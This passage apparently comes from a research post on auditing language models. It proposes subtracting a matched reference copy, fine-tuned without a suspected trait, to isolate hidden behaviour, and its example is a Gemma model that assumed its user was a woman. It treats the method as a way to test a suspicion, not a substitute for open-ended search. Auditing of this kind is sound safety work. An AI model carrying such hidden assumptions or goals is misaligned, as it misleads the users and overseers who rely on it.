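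A matched reference, like the oppositely trained copy that Fierro and Roger subtracted, might work better when an auditor suspects a particular cause. For the Gemma model that assumed its user was a woman, researchers could fine-tune a second copy on similar conversations without that assumption and use it as the reference. The shift to shorter answers would then probably cancel out. But the developer would need to know which part of the data to change, so this method can test a suspicion but can't replace an open-ended search.
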